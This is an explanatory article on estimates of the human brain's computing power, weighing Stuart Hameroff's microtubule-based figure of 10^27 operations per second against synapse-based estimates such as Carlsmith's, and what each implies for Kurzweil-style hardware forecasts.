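# The estimate that the brain performs 10^27 operations per second, and how to weigh speculative figures in brain-computer comparisons

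## What is counted when brains are compared with computers

Estimates of the human brain's computing power measure how many elementary steps of computation, or operations, it carries out each second. Most fall between 10^13 and 10^17, with 10^15 (a thousand trillion) a common central value, and are based on counting the signals that pass between brain cells. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001), an essay first published on the website KurzweilAI.net, arrives at 10^27, a trillion times that central value, by counting changes of shape in a protein inside those cells.

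Most of the gap between the estimates comes from differences in what they count. Poor measurement cannot explain a gap that wide, because neuroscientists know the number of cells in the brain to within about ten per cent and the number of connections between them to within a factor of ten or so.

### Neurons, synapses and microtubules

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, about 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

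A typical neuron has a cell body, branches that mostly receive signals (dendrites) and one long fibre that carries signals away (axon). The far end of the axon splits into many tips. Each tip meets another cell, usually at a dendrite, across a very narrow gap. This junction is called a synapse.

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping charged atoms in and out. If incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike runs down the axon. At the axon's tips, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap, bind to the receiving cell and raise or lower its voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of that effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience.

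The brain has between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses. Recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, many of them from hospital patients, often show resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second per neuron, and some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during a task. Spikes are only part of the brain's signaling. Some neurons exchange current directly, some chemicals spread through whole regions and alter the activity of many cells at once, and non-neuronal cells also send signals.

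Each neuron, like many other kinds of cell, contains microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Their walls consist of thirteen columns of units of a protein called tubulin. According to an interview published by the Brain Preservation Foundation, conventional neuroscience gives microtubules roles in cell division, the internal layout of the cell, transport within it, and the beating of the hair-like structures that some cells use to move. The 2001 essay adds computation to these roles. In the models it describes, each tubulin unit switches between two or more shapes within nanoseconds, influenced by its neighbours, and the resulting patterns process information.

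### Operations and FLOP/s

A biologist can point to a synapse or a tubulin under a microscope, but the size of an operation depends on who is counting. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines an operation as a relation between inputs and outputs that an analyst treats as basic for the purpose at hand. Adding two numbers can count as one operation, but so can any of the much simpler logic steps that an adding circuit performs to compute the sum.

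For computers, people usually count floating-point operations (FLOPs). A floating-point number is stored in a form like scientific notation, with digits and an exponent, and a FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Speed is measured in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, and 4 × 10^17 for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives about 5 × 10^16 for a single accelerator of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, but that is a peak rate for four-bit numbers, so its operations are less precise than those of a scientific machine.

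FLOP/s do not measure how much data a computer can store or how fast it can move that data, and either can limit the computer before its arithmetic speed does. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the memory to store the synaptic weights, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's figures assume that memory and communication are adequate, so they do not show by themselves which actual machine could do the work.

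Brains do not perform floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that every FLOP/s figure for a brain is therefore a translation, which is difficult because the exact timing of signals, the chemicals around a neuron and chance can all affect what the neuron does. The paper still uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Physical events, operations used and the machine requirement

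Comparisons between brains and computers often merge three quantities:

- **Physical events** are changes of state in brain matter, whether or not they carry information that the brain uses.
- **Operations the brain uses** are the steps that make a difference to what it perceives, decides or does.
- **The machine requirement** is the FLOP/s that a computer would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does.

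Suppose a shopkeeper adds two and three on an abacus by sliding two beads across, then three more. The beads contain more than 10^20 atoms, which vibrate trillions of times a second. These vibrations are physical events, but the sum depends on the five bead movements, which are the operations the abacus uses. A pocket calculator gets the same answer with one addition, which is the machine requirement. Counting vibrations as operations would rank the abacus above every computer on earth, and a heavy abacus above a light one.

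The same mistake is possible with a digital chip, even though engineers know exactly what happens at every level. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs about 3,000 transistors. Counting each transistor switch as one FLOP could therefore overstate the chip's arithmetic speed a thousandfold.

There is no fixed ratio between the number of operations a brain uses for a task and the number a computer would need. When a person multiplies two large numbers in their head, the brain uses a great many spikes to do what a computer does in one FLOP. In other cases the computer may need more operations than the brain. If a dendrite combines its inputs in a complicated way before the cell fires, a computer may need many FLOPs to reproduce that single step.

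Even the count of physical events varies widely with the event chosen. In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) count "bio-ops", which are elementary molecular changes that have a biological function. For the brain, their unit is the release or binding of one neurotransmitter molecule. They also give figures for coarser units. The table lists these figures beside the tubulin figure.

| Unit of counting | Number per second in one brain | Source |
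|---|---|---|
| Information in trains of spikes | a few times 10^12 | Lloyd and Reilly |
| Firings of neurons or synapses | 10^15 to 10^18 | Lloyd and Reilly |
| Neurotransmitter molecules released or bound | about 10^19 | Lloyd and Reilly |
| Proposed changes of shape in tubulin | about 10^27 | *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* |

Lloyd and Reilly's three figures for the same brain doing the same work span more than six orders of magnitude, although no facts are in dispute. The tubulin figure differs from them in its evidence as well as its size, because neurotransmitter release is textbook biology, whereas the essay takes the nanosecond switching of tubulin from models.

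A high count is also weak evidence of thought. Lloyd and Reilly put the bio-ops of the whole human body at 10^20 to 10^22 per second. The firing of neurons and synapses accounts for a few per cent of these at most, and nearly all the rest keep cells alive.

### What forecasters want the number for

Interest in the figure comes largely from attempts to predict when machines will match people. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both estimated the brain's computing power and plotted the growth of computer speed to find the year when it would reach that level. If computer speed doubled every eighteen months, raising the estimate from 10^15 to 10^27 operations per second would postpone the predicted date by about sixty years, since twelve orders of magnitude is about forty doublings.

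An obvious objection is that hardware does nothing without the right software, which may be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted this and offered further arguments in response. Machine learning makes the objection more specific, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train. He wrote his survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra was using brain-based estimates to work out what training an advanced AI system might cost.

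All of these forecasts depend on the machine requirement. A count of physical events can be used as an estimate of it only if there is reason to think that the events contribute to computation and that a computer would have to reproduce each one.

### Why "equivalent to the brain" has no single meaning

Hardware forecasts tend to speak of computers "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith argues that the word can mean several different things, and he illustrates the problem with an analogy. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river whose only existing bridge is steel. She can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks are equivalent to the steel bridge, at least until she says what she wants to know.

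On the plainest reading, the equivalent figure is the minimum FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. The brain is only one system that performs them, so studying it may show that a certain number of FLOP/s is enough without showing how many fewer would do. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient for at least some tasks. If he is right, the brain is a better guide to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

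Another reading adds that the computer must do the tasks in the way the brain does them. It is hard to say how close the resemblance has to be. Simulating every molecule is presumably unnecessary, but copying only the division of labour between the two hemispheres seems too little. Appealing to "the brain's algorithm" does not settle the matter, because one physical system can run many algorithms at once, at different levels of description. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, playing the video game *Donkey Kong*. A faithful copy might reproduce its transistors, or only its logic gates, or only the overall plan of the chip, and each choice gives a different number of FLOP/s. Insisting on the lowest level does not help either, because imitating a V100 would then require far more than the 10^14 FLOP/s it performs.

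A forecaster might prefer to ask about systems that people could find, such as the first machines that engineers will build to do these tasks, or whatever a process like evolution would produce. Carlsmith considers this question the most relevant to predicting dates. It is also the hardest to answer from neuroscience, because it depends on which research programmes and training methods succeed.

Finally, one can ask how many operations per second the brain performs, as if this were a hardware specification. In the broad sense, opening or closing an ion channel (a gate in a neuron's membrane) and sending a spike through a synapse are both operations, but the first happens far more often. "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it," Carlsmith writes. Anyone making an estimate, whether from synapses or tubulin, has to explain why that unit is the right one and how many FLOPs would replace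 each unit.

Carlsmith drops equivalence and looks for enough computing power to perform the tasks. Others still speak of equivalence but use the term more loosely. Sharma says that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", and uses the brain as a rough yardstick, with a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s and an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten either way.

### Three meanings of "upper bound"

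Calling 10^27 operations per second an "upper bound" can mean that it is the highest published estimate, a limit set by physics, or an amount of computation known to be enough to match the brain. These are very different claims, and the size of the figure alone doesn't show that the true value is lower.

Physical limits set an upper bound on how many operations per second a brain could perform, whereas the highest published estimate can always be exceeded by a later one. However, a physical bound may be too high to be useful. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, with a memory that would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Tighter bounds take account of the brain's modest power supply and of Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information.

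A forecaster would most like to know how much computing power is enough to match the brain's performance. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under ten per cent. These are his personal estimates, and the science is unsettled. He lists microtubules among the mechanisms his survey does not examine.

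The figure of 10^27 is an upper bound only in the first sense, and even then with a qualification. It is near the top of the published estimates of what the brain itself does, but some estimates of the computation needed to simulate the brain's molecules are higher. Carlsmith lists one of about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s and another of 10^43. The 2001 essay obtained 10^27 by multiplying a number of neurons by a number of tubulins and an assumed switching rate, not from a physical limit, so a faster assumed rate would have given a larger product.

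The essay does not claim that 10^27 operations per second would be enough for a machine to match the brain, either. It lists, among the puzzles of consciousness, the physicist Roger Penrose's view that consciousness involves something no algorithm can capture. If he is right, no number of FLOP/s would reproduce it. Whether 10^27 could still be a physical upper limit for the brain, or enough for a machine to match it, depends on later evidence from laboratory studies of microtubules, the energy available to the brain, and what AI systems achieve on hardware of known speed.

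## The case for counting tubulins

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, has argued since the 1980s that microtubules process information. He wrote *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, where the figure of 10^27 comes from multiplying three numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^7 tubulins per neuron × 10^9 switches per second = 10^27 operations per second

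Hameroff had published the same calculation three years earlier in a journal of the Royal Society, with more detail on its inputs. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hameroff (1998) multiplied the number of tubulins in a neuron by their switching rate to get 10^16 operations per second, then multiplied that by the number of neurons. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that a computer would need about 10^16 calculations per second to reproduce the functions of every region of the brain, which is about the same as Hameroff's figure for a single neuron.

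### Where the three inputs come from

The neuron count is the most reliable input. Hameroff's 10^11 is the measured 86 billion rounded up, which raises the total by less than a fifth.

Hameroff cites a 1994 paper by Yu and Bass for the number of tubulins. He uses 10^7 per cell both for cells in general and for brain neurons, which is odd because a neuron has a long axon and many dendrites to fill with microtubules. A rough check suggests that 10^7 is too low. The 2001 essay equates 15 micrometres of microtubule with 2,000 tubulins, which fits the spacing along one column of the microtubule's wall. A microtubule has thirteen columns, so 10^7 tubulins would make less than six millimetres of it. A single axon can be much longer than that and hold many microtubules side by side. The 1998 paper also mentions 10^19 tubulins for the whole brain, ten times what 10^7 per neuron would give.

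The switching rate, which Hameroff takes from theory, has the weakest support. From 1968 onwards, the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed that the energy in a living cell could make the electric charges in its proteins vibrate in step. In Hameroff's account, these vibrations occur about a billion times per second, and each one acts as a clock tick.

Rasmussen and colleagues built the clock into a computer simulation in 1990. They treated a microtubule as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by a fixed rule at each tick. Each tubulin has two possible states, with its electric charge in a slightly different place in each. At each tick, the program adds up the electrical forces on a tubulin from its six neighbours, which lie at unequal distances because the lattice is skewed. The sum determines the tubulin's next state. Over eight one-nanosecond steps, patterns of the two states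 move along the tube, meet and produce new patterns. Hameroff cites the work as evidence that microtubules could process information, transmit it and learn.

A simulation like this can show what a lattice of tubulins would do if they switched every nanosecond, but the modeller chooses the time step, so the result is not evidence that real tubulins switch that often.

Hameroff argues that the speed is possible, citing research showing that the large movements on which a protein's function generally depends take between ten picoseconds and a nanosecond (1,000 picoseconds). In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), Hameroff and Penrose gave a wider range, from ten picoseconds to a microsecond. Switching once a microsecond would reduce the total from 10^27 to 10^24, with everything else unchanged.

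The microtubule movements that the 2001 essay lists as observed are slower still. One experiment found vibrations at 100 to 650 per second, and another found kinks that moved along the microtubule at 2,000 tubulins per second. At 650 switches per second, the same multiplication gives less than 10^21 operations per second. A single tubulin could switch faster than a whole microtubule vibrates, and other laboratories have since looked for faster signals. But the estimate is about a million times higher if the rate comes from the theory rather than from these observations.

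The multiplication also implicitly counts one operation for every tubulin at every tick, whether or not the tubulin changes state or anything else in the cell responds. The product is therefore a capacity, the most that the lattice could do if Fröhlich's clock ran everywhere and all the time. Hameroff's wording is consistent with this, since he writes of a potential increase in the brain's "computational capacity" and does not claim to have counted events.

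### How the inputs changed

Hameroff and others have published several versions of the sum. The highest total, 10^28, dates back to the physicist Dimitri Nanopoulos. His *Theory of Brain Function, Quantum Mechanics and Superstrings* (1995) combined the microtubule hypothesis with a mechanism from string theory, and he acknowledged the "rather speculative nature" of his ideas.

The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) reached the same total differently, starting with memory. He assigned 100 kilobytes to each microtubule and a gigabyte to each neuron, which implies about 10,000 microtubules per neuron. Ten billion neurons then hold 10^19 bytes, and if these change about once a nanosecond, the brain performs 10^28 "flops". He called the result conservative.

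Some of his inputs are low and others high. His ten billion neurons are about an eighth of the measured number, but if each tubulin stores one bit, a gigabyte needs eight billion tubulins, 800 times as many as Hameroff's 10^7. Calling the operations "flops" also overstates them, since changing one stored byte is much simpler than a floating-point operation.

Tuszynski published a total of 10^28 operations per second, but Carlsmith lists his estimate as 10^21, which is ten million times lower. Tuszynski assumed 10^19 bytes, each changing about a billion times a second. To get 10^21, each byte would have to change only a hundred times a second. Carlsmith's entry may reflect a different calculation or a slip.

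In 2009 Hameroff spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence, and a reporter blogging from the hall for The New Atlantis (2009) recorded his figure as 10^25 operations per second. Two years later Penrose and Hameroff used 10^8 tubulins per neuron and 10^7 switches per second, for a total of 10^26 operations per second. By 2014 they had raised the count again, to 10^9 tubulins per neuron, and they gave 10 megahertz (10^7 per second) as an example clock speed.

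| Version | Neurons | Tubulins per neuron | Changes per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff, 1998 and 2001 | 10^11 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^27 |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | 10^10 | one gigabyte of states | about 10^9 | 10^28 |
| Hameroff's 2009 talk, in The New Atlantis | not reported | not reported | not reported | 10^25 |
| Penrose and Hameroff, 2011 | 10^11 | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^26 |
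| Hameroff and Penrose, 2014 | 10^11 (assumed here) | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^27 (product of these inputs) |

Between 1998 and 2011, the estimated number of tubulins per neuron rose tenfold and the estimated switching rate fell a hundredfold. The 2014 inputs raise the number of tubulins another tenfold, which offsets the slower rate and returns the product to 10^27. Multiplying the original number of tubulins by the slower rate gives the 2009 figure of 10^25, although the blog does not show how Hameroff obtained it.

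The totals all lie within a factor of a thousand, but this agreement is weak support for any of them, because the versions share a method and, in most cases, an author. The inputs have changed by factors of a hundred or more between versions.

The event being counted has also changed. In the early versions, a tubulin switches by changing shape. Hameroff and Penrose explain that this moves atomic nuclei, which takes energy and gives off heat, and that their recent papers no longer rely on it. Those papers instead place the information in the tubulin's electric dipole, the separation between its positive and negative charge. This revision answers part of an objection about the brain's power supply, but the 10^27 of 2001 and the 10^27 implied by the 2014 inputs now describe different physical events.

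### Single cells and the insides of neurons

Hameroff begins his case for looking inside the neuron with organisms that have no neurons. The single-celled *Paramecium* can swim, avoid obstacles, and find food and mates without a synapse, and the slime mould *Physarum* can escape from mazes. Hameroff and Penrose quote the neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington, who suggested decades earlier that the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffold that includes microtubules, might serve in place of nerves in such creatures. They argue that if one cell can do all this, it is strange to treat a neuron as a simple switch.

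The argument shows that cells can process information without synapses, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that switching tubulins are responsible. A single cell also has chemical signals and a membrane with a voltage across it, and microtubules could help it swim simply by moving the hair-like structures on its surface.

Hameroff assigns about 10^7 tubulins to a typical cell, which gives the single-celled *Paramecium* the same 10^16 operations per second as a neuron, and he suggests that this capacity could account for its behaviour. But 10^16 is also Kurzweil's estimate for a human being. Either controlling a *Paramecium* takes as much computation as running a human brain, or the count includes a huge number of switches that don't affect what the cell does. The second explanation is much easier to believe, and it would apply to neurons too.

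Hameroff's other main argument is that the usual models of neurons leave out too much. In the 2001 essay, he calls treating a neuron as a unit that is either on or off "an insult to neurons", and he repeated the complaint in an interview with Danaylov (2013), *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*. The omissions he lists include signals between dendrites, direct channels between the interiors of neighbouring cells (gap junctions), and the apparent randomness of neural activity, which might be the visible effect of processes at a smaller scale.

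The 2014 paper offers some evidence for this argument. In the standard model, a neuron's firing threshold is fixed. But Naundorf and colleagues found that in cortical neurons of awake animals, the threshold varies considerably from one spike to the next. Hameroff and Penrose infer that something other than the inputs, the synaptic weights and the summed voltage helps determine whether the cell fires, and they propose that this additional factor comes from microtubules.

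They also point out that microtubules are well suited to do so. Neurons don't divide once formed, so they never have to take their microtubules apart to separate chromosomes, as dividing cells do. In dendrites and cell bodies, the microtubules are short, run in both directions and connect to one another through other proteins. Special caps keep them from falling apart, which might make them suitable for long-term memory.

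A varying threshold is good evidence that the simplest model of a neuron leaves something out, but it does not show what. Many researchers who want more detailed models add the missing detail in the dendrites and the membrane, which takes far less computation than modeling tubulins. The stability of microtubules shows that they could store information. For the tubulin count to measure computation, the cell would also have to write and read that information, billions of times a second according to the original figures.

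### The further claim about quantum states

The 10^27 figure is a classical count, in which each tubulin is in one definite state at any moment, like a bit in an ordinary computer. Hameroff and Penrose make a further claim about quantum states in their theory of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), and readers often confuse the two claims.

Hameroff's view of microtubules as very powerful computers predates his work with Penrose. According to Danaylov's biographical note, Hameroff's 1987 book, *Ultimate Computing*, closed with a vision of human consciousness downloaded into large arrays of microtubules. He later came to believe that no amount of computation alone could explain conscious experience, and in the early 1990s he began to work with Penrose.

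In Orch OR, tubulins first compute classically. Some then enter a quantum superposition, in which a particle or molecule is in two states at once. Superpositions normally break down on contact with their surroundings, so Hameroff proposes that a gel forms around the microtubules and briefly isolates them. During this phase, the tubulins act as elements of a quantum computer and explore many combinations of states together.

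Penrose contributed an account of how the phase ends. In general relativity, mass curves space and time. He argues that a mass in two places at once must curve them in two ways at once, that this arrangement is unstable, and that it collapses into one of the alternatives without any outside disturbance. He calls this collapse objective reduction. It takes a time T = ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy of the separation between the two arrangements. More mass in superposition therefore collapses faster. In *The conscious connection*, Hameroff and Powell estimate that a single isolated electron would take about ten million years to collapse.

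According to the theory, each collapse in the brain is a moment of conscious experience. The states that emerge are neither random nor the result of any algorithm, and they influence the cell's synapses and firing. The theory is called "orchestrated" because proteins attached to the microtubules tune the process beforehand.

Hameroff calculated how many tubulins an event would require. Some brain rhythms repeat about forty times a second, or every 25 milliseconds, and a collapse after 25 milliseconds would need 2 × 10^10 tubulins in superposition. If each neuron has 10^7 tubulins and a tenth of them take part, that requires 20,000 neurons. A 500-millisecond event would need only 10^9 tubulins, or 1,000 neurons.

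None of this produces the figure of 10^27. If 25-millisecond events followed one another without a break, the collapses would settle the states of about 8 × 10^11 tubulins per second, about fifteen orders of magnitude below 10^27. This doesn't measure what Orch OR could compute, because a quantum computer's power doesn't depend simply on how many states it settles. The classical count could be correct even if tubulins never enter superpositions, and Orch OR could be true even if tubulins switch far less often than once a nanosecond.

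Kurzweil quotes Seth Lloyd, who doubts that microtubules compute as Penrose and Hameroff propose because the brain is hot and wet, conditions that quickly destroy quantum states. This is a serious objection to Orch OR, and Hameroff acknowledged in 1998 that living cells seem too warm and wet at first sight. It doesn't affect the classical count, which needs no superpositions. That count depends on the switching rate and on whether the switches have a function in the cell.

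Hameroff takes the larger number to show that neurons are more complicated than the standard account allows. He does not think it explains consciousness, which in his view also requires Penrose's physics. He wrote in 1998 that even a vast increase in computational complexity would not by itself resolve the hard questions, and he repeated the point in 2001, immediately after deriving 10^27.

### From orders of magnitude to years

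The number has nevertheless reappeared in arguments about the singularity, a term that Kurzweil and others use for a future in which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and changes life in unpredictable ways. Hameroff gave his figure of 10^25 at the 2009 summit to an audience that largely expected such a future. The New Atlantis's reporter objected that neither brains nor computers have a fundamental unit to count.

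Others have used the figure more casually. One poster in the Straight Dope message board thread *Why is the computer singularity not coming until 2045?* compared 10^27 with Kurzweil's 10^16 and concluded that Kurzweil should add a couple of years to his prediction, but the correct adjustment is much larger.

The gap between 10^15 and 10^27 is about forty doublings. Computers would take forty years to close it if their speed for the same price doubled every year, and eighty if it doubled every two years. In an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil explains that thirty doublings lead to a billion, while thirty ordinary steps lead to thirty.

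The calculation also depends on the starting point. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 is ten times the common central value, which leaves a gap of eleven orders of magnitude, or about 37 doublings. He also gives a higher estimate, 10^19, for a simulation that includes the more complicated behaviour of individual neurons and connections. From that estimate, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, or 27 doublings.

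### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil had already answered a general form of this objection in a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his predictions by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

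Five years later Kurzweil applied the argument to microtubules, and his estimate of the delay that a factor of a billion would cause had fallen to about twenty-four years. He also disputed the premise, writing that successful models of brain regions left out microtubules and that Lloyd Watts's simulation of human hearing needed far less computation than the neurons it imitated. If the brain did use quantum computing, he argued, engineers could build quantum computers. The New Atlantis reported that at the 2009 summit he said a machine could pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a person, without quantum computing.

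Kurzweil's delays are shorter than steady growth would give. With one doubling a year, growth by factors of a thousand, a million and a billion would take about ten, twenty and thirty years. Kurzweil expects growth itself to speed up, so each further factor of a thousand takes less time than the one before. He calls this "double" exponential growth in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

The appendix to the 2005 book derives it in two steps. Kurzweil first assumes that the speed of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of computers. Together these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. Fitted to twentieth-century machines, the model becomes:

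calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula implies a doubling time of about fourteen months in 2005, eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2050. It reproduces Kurzweil's published dates of about 2023 for $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second and about 2049 for it to buy 10^26, his figure for all human brains together. It also reproduces his delays to within a year. The table extends the calculation to the gaps that matter for the tubulin count, always starting from 10^16.

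| Error factor | Doublings | Delay at one doubling a year | Delay at one every two years | Delay from Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10 | 10 years | 20 years | 9 years |
| 10^6 | 20 | 20 years | 40 years | 16 years |
| 10^9 | 30 | 30 years | 60 years | 24 years |
| 10^11 | 37 | 37 years | 73 years | 28 years |
| 10^12 | 40 | 40 years | 80 years | 30 years |

The largest factor Kurzweil considered was a billion, but 10^27 exceeds his estimate by a factor of a hundred billion. By his formula, the tubulin count would delay a $1,000 computer equal to the brain from about 2023 to about 2051. That delay is slightly longer than any in his reply, but his general point still holds, because exponential growth would make up even this enormous factor in a few decades. By his account, physics would not prevent this, since a one-kilogram computer could potentially perform 10^42 calculations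 per second.

The delay is as short as the formula says only if growth accelerates, which we can check against the hardware prices Carlsmith gives. For 2020, the formula predicts slightly more than 10^15 calculations per second for $1,000. The V100 provides 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, about a hundred times less, and the formula predicted 10^13 for 2013. Fugaku provides even less, at 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s for $1,000.

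The comparison is imperfect because neither machine was the cheapest source of arithmetic in 2020, and Kurzweil's "calculations" may not be floating-point operations. Still, a hundredfold shortfall over fifteen years is hard to explain by definitions alone, and it suggests that steady doubling is a safer assumption than acceleration.

Starting from the V100's price in 2020, the computing power that $1,000 buys must double ten times to reach 10^16 FLOP/s and about 47 times to reach 10^27. It would reach those levels in 2030 and 2067 if it doubled every year, or in 2040 and 2113 if it doubled every two years. A buyer with $1 billion could reach both levels twenty doublings earlier, but under steady growth the gap between them would still be 37 or 73 years.

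## The case for counting spikes at synapses

The lower estimates of the brain's computing power, including the common central value of 10^15, also come from multiplying three numbers. Carlsmith sets out the most careful version:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike received = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The last input converts each event in the brain into the arithmetic a computer would do in its place, so the result, unlike Hameroff's product, is an estimate of the computing power a machine would need.

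### Why the synapse is the unit

A neuron can affect behaviour only through the signals it sends to other cells. If a model receives the same signals as a real neuron and responds with the same signals, it can replace that neuron, no matter what it leaves out about the cell's interior. Carlsmith first encountered this argument through Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The argument doesn't settle whether microtubules compute. If they do, a model would have to reproduce their effect on the cell's signals, which may take far less computation than simulating each tubulin.

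The simplest model of a neuron is a point-neuron model, which ignores the cell's shape and interior and treats it as one unit that sums weighted inputs and fires. In such a model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one addition, or one FLOP.

Some of the experts whom Carlsmith interviewed argue that a neuron's input-output behaviour must be fairly simple because so little information goes in and out. On rough assumptions, a neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send about 10. But computing a small output from a small input can take an enormous number of operations. Factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took some 900 years of processor time. Neurons probably don't factor integers, but the example shows that knowing what a model must reproduce does not tell us how few operations it needs to do so.

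### The three inputs

Most sources put the average number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000. Synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death, so they are much harder to count than neurons.

The firing rate has been harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show averages between 0.01 and 10. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated from energy use that the cortex can sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if all his assumptions lean towards spikes using little energy. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

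Lennie's result is hard to reconcile with recordings from people, which often show resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. This may be partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that over 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings can miss them. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy calculation and uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. He considers a rate of 10 possible, which would raise the top of his compute estimate to 10^18 FLOP/s, but very much doubts 100.

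The number of FLOPs per spike is the weakest input, because it is a judgement about modelling and nobody can measure it directly. The low value of 1 comes from the point-neuron model. The high value starts from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs to follow the current at a synapse as it rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith rounds this up to 100 as a safety margin for anything else he may have missed.

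These FLOPs can be fairly low-precision. Published estimates of the precision of synaptic weights and membrane voltages range from less than one bit to about seven, so Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit arithmetic would be adequate. Synapses are also partly random, since a spike releases neurotransmitter only some of the time. A computer can imitate simple randomness with little computation, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

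### Firing decisions and learning

A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but a simulation usually updates every neuron at each time step, often 1,000 times a second or more, whereas a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives. These differences roughly cancel, so the neuron updates are not negligible. The number of operations they require depends on the model chosen.

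| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 10^17 |

A rectified linear unit, common in artificial neural networks, outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many firing patterns that biologists observe. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the currents through the ion channels in the membrane, but the single-compartment version gives the whole cell one voltage. None of the three represents the branching of the dendrites, and some researchers think that including it would require much more computation.

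Carlsmith takes the first and last rows as his low and high values, so firing decisions need about as much computation as synapses and leave the overall range unchanged. They could need less. Christiano suggests that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then calculate all its spikes for that period at once.

Learning is harder to cost, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain does it. Carlsmith compares several candidates:

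- Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side, at perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update.
- Gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error, roughly doubles the cost of running a network.
- A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. It might multiply the cost by anything from 2 to 30.

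He concludes that 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike would cover learning too. That estimate includes the changes that take place in a working brain, but not the compute needed to train an AI system from scratch.

Energy use gives this some support. By Lennie's figures, the neocortex uses more than half its energy on ordinary signalling, so learning probably doesn't dominate the brain's work. However, a chemical process can use very little energy and still take a lot of computation to simulate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording has suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. Carlsmith ranks learning among his largest uncertainties, but argues that ignorance about it doesn't justify making a high figure the best guess.

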